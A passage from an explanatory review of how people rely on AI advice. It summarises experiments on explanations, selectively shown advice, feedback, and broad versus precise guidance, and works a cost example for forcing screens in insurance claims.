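With the AI's explanation, students followed more of the correct advice and corrected more of the wrong advice, and few remedies achieve both. They also rated it the clearest kind of support, and it was the only one that raised their scores above the 60% they would have got by copying every answer. They still left more than half of the system's mistakes uncorrected.

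This looks inconsistent with Bansal's and Marusich's experiments, in which explanations made people accept more advice without improving their decisions. One possible reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the text, which someone predicting a stranger's income can't do. In the visual puzzles, students had to turn sentences back into shapes. Those who read explanations corrected 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance. The 27 students in the first study also became more confident after reading or seeing an explanation, but no more accurate.

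The logic result should be replicated before designers rely on it. The groups were small, and the participants were science and engineering students, who may be unusually good at following an argument. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one may be a copying mistake. Cohen and colleagues point out that the puzzles and the logic questions differed in AI model and explanation quality as well as in task.

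### Showing advice only when it helps

Another approach is to withhold advice on cases where it would do more harm than good. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of showing advice on a case as

value = chance of error without advice − chance of error with advice

If people misidentify a blurry photograph 40% of the time alone and 15% of the time with advice, the advice lowers their error rate by 25 percentage points. If they misidentify a clear photograph 5% of the time alone and 8% with advice, the advice raises their error rate by 3 points, and the system should not give it. When the system can advise on only a limited number of cases, it should advise on those where doing so lowers the error rate most.

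A person makes a given decision either with advice or without it, so nobody can directly compare the two. The researchers therefore trained a model on past cases that some people had judged alone and others with advice. They first tested it on existing records. People had sorted emails into genuine and fraudulent with 79% accuracy without advice and 76% with it. The researchers estimated that accuracy would have been about 81% if people had seen advice only on the cases the model chose, which were at most 30% of the total. For noisy photographs, accuracy was 77% without advice, 85% with it and at best 86% with selected advice, so withholding advice gained very little.

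In two further studies with 545 people, either the model or the participant decided when advice appeared. People identified photographs slightly more accurately when the model decided (80% against 77%). For emails, accuracy was about equal (82% and 83%). Neither study had a group that always saw advice, so they can't show whether selective advice works better than constant advice.

In the email study, participants followed 96% of the advice they had asked for and 85% of the advice that appeared unasked. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people value things more when they have chosen them. People probably also ask for advice when they have no idea of the answer, and would then follow it even if it had appeared unasked. This could be a problem for designs that put advice behind a button, because a person who clicks may be ready to accept whatever appears.

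Cohen and colleagues calculated the score for a rule that used the AI's answer to a visual puzzle when the AI's top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and the student's answer otherwise. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with the students' 60.5%. But the calculation used answers that students had already given, and they might have answered differently if they had known they would decide only the hard puzzles.

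### Feedback, exposure to errors and practice

Telling people how their decisions turned out helped those in the betting game learn which confidence scores to believe, and made those in Li and colleagues' income experiment less influenced by the system's confidence.

Feedback is less useful when nothing visible distinguishes right advice from wrong. Peter Zhang's students, who saw the correct answer to every question, learned roughly how good their adviser was but hardly learned when to doubt it. Feedback also requires someone to find the correct answer. A weather forecaster has it the next day, but a doctor who dismisses a shadow on a lung may not learn for years whether that was a mistake.

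Showing people an adviser's mistakes during training may make them more watchful, but it can also lead them to reject good advice, as happened in Dietvorst's experiments. People probably learn more from errors that follow a pattern. A radiologist who learns that a system often misses fractures near the wrist can check that area closely and keep trusting the system elsewhere. According to Ma and colleagues, Cabrera's group found that describing how an AI system behaved on particular kinds of cases helped people notice its failures and rely on it more where it was accurate.

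Bainbridge recommended regular practice without the aid to protect the skill people need to check its advice. People miss the aid's correct advice while they practise, so practising on old cases with known answers would be safer than practising on patients. Her paper includes no test of how much practice is enough.

### Advice that teaches

An adviser can also give a rule and leave the user to apply it. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri compared this broad advice with precise instructions in a game about driving an electric car. Players decided where to stop and how much to charge, without knowing exactly how much traffic would delay them. Precise advice told them, for example, to stop and charge 60%, while broad advice told them to charge enough for this stretch of road and the next. Both came from the same optimal strategy. Players were scored from 0 for the worst possible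 time to 1 for the best.

In the first experiment, with 90 people, precise advice worked much better than broad advice while players were receiving it. By the last round with advice, in the harder traffic condition, players with precise advice scored 0.95 and those with broad advice 0.65. The precise-advice group also did better on the same map after the advice stopped. On a longer map, the broad-advice group did better (0.70 versus 0.62), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

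Of the players who came close to the best strategy with broad advice, 76% kept to it afterwards, compared with 55% of those who did so with precise advice. This difference is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the players who did well with broad advice were probably better at the game to begin with. They had to work out the amount themselves, whereas almost anyone can follow an instruction to charge 60%.

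The second experiment, with 400 people, gives better evidence. While advice was available, players given precise advice again scored higher than those given broad advice, 0.98 to 0.92. One set of players later faced the same map with different traffic. Among those whose advice had come without an explanation, players given broad advice scored 0.87 and players given precise advice scored 0.72. On a new, longer map, all groups scored 0.86. Broad advice seems to help when conditions have changed enough to make the old precise instructions useless, but not so much that the broad rule is hard to apply.

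Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's model shows how a designer could weigh these results. Broad advice is better if the weight on performance with the advice is below

later gain / (immediate loss + later gain) = 0.15 / (0.06 + 0.15), or about 0.71

So the designer should prefer broad advice if how people do without advice, under moderately changed conditions, makes up more than about 29% of what matters. The exact figure is uncertain because the groups behind the 0.15 had only about 33 people each. Someone who has to work out an amount herself might notice a bad rule or misapply a good one, and because the advice was always right, the experiments can't show which is more common.

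### Whether the effects last

The evidence for most of these remedies comes only from short sessions. Buçinca's experiment took people 15 minutes on average, Ma's took 15 to 20, and half the players in the first driving experiment finished within 40 minutes. A forcing screen that works for 15 minutes may not work in its third month, when users have learned to click through it. The effects of training could also fade, or people could get better at using advice with practice.

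The four-week study of news judgements comes closest to a long test of whether AI advice improves people's skills, and it found no lasting gain. Its chatbot wasn't designed to withhold answers or make people practise, so one designed to teach that way might have worked better.

### When a remedy stops paying

Suppose an insurance clerk decides 100 claims with an AI system's recommendations. She accepts 60% of its wrong recommendations and 95% of its right ones. With a forcing screen, she accepts 30% of the wrong ones and 85% of the right ones. Whenever she rejects a recommendation, a supervisor decides the claim correctly, at a cost of $50. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs $250, so rejecting one saves $200 after paying for the supervisor. The screen also takes up $1 of the clerk's time per claim.

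If e is the system's error rate, the screen pays when

0.30 × e × $200 > 0.10 × (1 − e) × $50 + $1

The two sides are equal at an error rate of about 9.2%. The table shows the result for 100 claims and how much a mistake would have to cost for the screen to break even.

| System's error rate | Extra mistakes caught | Extra right advice rejected | Gain or loss | Break-even cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
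| 20% | 6 | 8 | +$700 | $133 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | +$50 | $233 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 9.5 | −$275 | $433 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 9.8 | −$470 | $1,033 |

The screen halves how often the clerk accepts wrong advice in every row, but it loses money once the system's error rate is low enough, unless mistakes are expensive. An insurer that installed the screen for a system with a 20% error rate should therefore reconsider it when the supplier cuts the rate to 5%. The break-even point would be lower if the clerk accepted a larger share of the errors as they became rarer, because the screen could then prevent more of them.

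Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the cases where it is likely to help. Suppose the system is wrong on 5 of the 100 claims, and 4 of those are among the 20 claims with the lowest confidence scores. If the screen appears only on those 20, the clerk catches 1.2 more mistakes but also rejects 1.6 more correct recommendations. The insurer gains $240 − $80 − $20 = $140, whereas it would lose $275 by using the screen on every claim. This works only if most of the errors are among the claims with low scores. The clerk may also start to treat a claim without the screen as safe, which would make her less likely to catch the fifth mistake.
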